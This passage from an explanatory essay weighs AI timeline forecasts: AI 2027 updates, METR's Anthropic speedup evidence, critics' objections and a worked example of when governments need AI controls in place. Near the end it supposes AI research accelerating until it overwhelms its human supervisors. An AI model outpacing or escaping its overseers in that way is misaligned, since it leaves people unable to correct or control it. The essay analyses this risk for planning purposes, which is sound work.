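As part of their response, they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because slower growth then fitted the data better.

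The filtering assumes that the model was right and that the world happened to follow one of its rarer paths. But the model may be wrong, in which case the few simulations that match the new data may still predict the future badly. The authors looked for mistakes in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and extending the speedups that its staff reported gave mid-2028. These methods don't include further acceleration from automation, so their agreement on roughly the next eighteen months is some support for an early date. But they are hardly independent, because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

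METR's range was also wide. If Anthropic's total speedup was only 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's share would be a speedup of about 1.2, the same as the figure assumed for May. The November forecast would then be based on an acceleration that hadn't happened.

### How the authors graded themselves

In August, AI Futures Project estimated that AI had progressed 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, up from about 65% in April. The group calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed.

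The authors thought they were right to name coding automation as the main development of early 2026. They predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, and Epoch's index showed a gap of about seven. But they also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and nothing suggests that it did. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, which hadn't risen in the survey they had chosen. They suspect that they picked a bad measure.

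Publishing these mistakes makes the forecasts more credible, but the authors graded them themselves. They also removed some older predictions from the August comparison, including ones about benchmarks in mid-2025. The overall pace also combines very different things. Three months after they put that pace at 70% to 90%, they judged AI's contribution to research to be five months ahead of the scenario.

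### Objections and replies

The Independent reports that Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Its authors would agree that it is a story, but they wanted its details to be specific enough to check, and several have turned out to be wrong. In that remark, Marcus doesn't say which step in the chain is implausible.

According to Antena 3, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, thinks AI would need many more practical skills for the scenario to happen, and that real-world inertia will delay a complete change in society. This affects the later parts of the scenario more than the first steps, which take place on computers inside AI companies. Superintelligence could exist for some time before most of society had changed.

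The original forecasters also disagreed with each other. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the AI 2027 timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters predicted. Kokotajlo later wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, but he changed his mind in light of evidence from 2026.

Naam extends his criticism of benchmarks to these forecasts. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark, and cites internal data from Google and OpenAI. The August model partly addresses this criticism because it already gave coding uplift more weight than time horizons. But METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on the kind of well-specified tests that Naam distrusts, and Naam had little data from Anthropic. Comparable records of real work from all three companies would help settle the disagreement.

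The secrecy around METR's evidence is another problem. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and critics question METR's independence because it relies on the company's cooperation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). One sceptic said the published report was missing too much. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried about an explosion, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

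In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns equally against plans that fail if AI develops faster than expected and plans that depend on everything happening in 2027.

### Two forecasters who agree on 2030

Suppose two forecasters both expect an automated coder in January 2030. Ana expects superintelligence one year later, and Ben expects it ten years later. Their government's plan for independent control of the most powerful AI systems takes three years to put into force.

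| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2030 | 2030 |
| Superintelligence | 2031 | 2040 |
| Controls in force if work starts in 2030 | 2033, two years too late | 2033, seven years early |
| Latest year to start | 2028 | 2037 |

Ana and Ben would give the same answer in a survey that covered only the first milestone. But a government that waits for the automated coder has already failed if Ana is right, while it still has seven years to test and correct its controls if Ben is right.

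Real forecasters also disagree in this way. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave dates close to Lifland's but expected an automated coder slightly earlier and TED-AI slightly later, which makes the gap between them longer.

Most forecasters are also unsure which of the two is right. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three. A three-year response that started with the automated coder would therefore have a 60% chance of being too late. If officials prepared enough in advance to act within one year, that chance would fall to 30%.

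An early automated coder might also leave less time before the later steps. Among the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerated faster than the AI 2027 model, about twice the share in all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern is right. He thinks a later start could make the takeoff extremely fast, because companies would have far more computing power by then.

### An explosion that starts before AGI

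The group calls the period after the first superhuman AI researcher is developed "the intelligence explosion", and TED-AI arrives during it. If AGI means TED-AI, the explosion starts before AGI in this model. A superhuman AI researcher needs to code and choose experiments well, but it doesn't need to match the best lawyers or historians.

The order could be reversed under a weaker definition of AGI, such as matching the skill of the median adult. The model has no milestone for that level. It uses the same formulas before and after each milestone, so nothing sudden happens when AI reaches one.

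The model is less informative about whether a research explosion would produce general ability. It converts skill at AI research into skill at everything else by a method the group describes as very rough. The model allows for a gap between the superhuman researcher and TED-AI but assumes that progress in research eventually closes it. The gap could be long if narrow skills improved much faster than broad ones, which Cunningham and colleagues consider possible.

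The model makes a similar assumption about superintelligence. In some simulations the explosion dies out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after companies have added much more computing power. The model treats this only as a delay in reaching superintelligence. It has no separate outcome for a world in which AI research accelerates for a year, overwhelms the people supervising it, and stops well short of superintelligence. Such a world would still need controls on the speed of research, and a government that planned only for superintelligence might not have them.

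*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios, ranging from an AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The scenarios differ on two variables, one of which is whether automated AI research leads to rapid growth in capabilities. An explosion is therefore one possible result of automating research, and governments can also plan for futures without one.

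The centre also warns that power may concentrate among the companies that control models, chips and data centres, and it recommends stronger cybersecurity and more resilient economies and institutions. Many of these measures would be useful even if progress stalled, Ben turned out to be right, or superintelligence never came.
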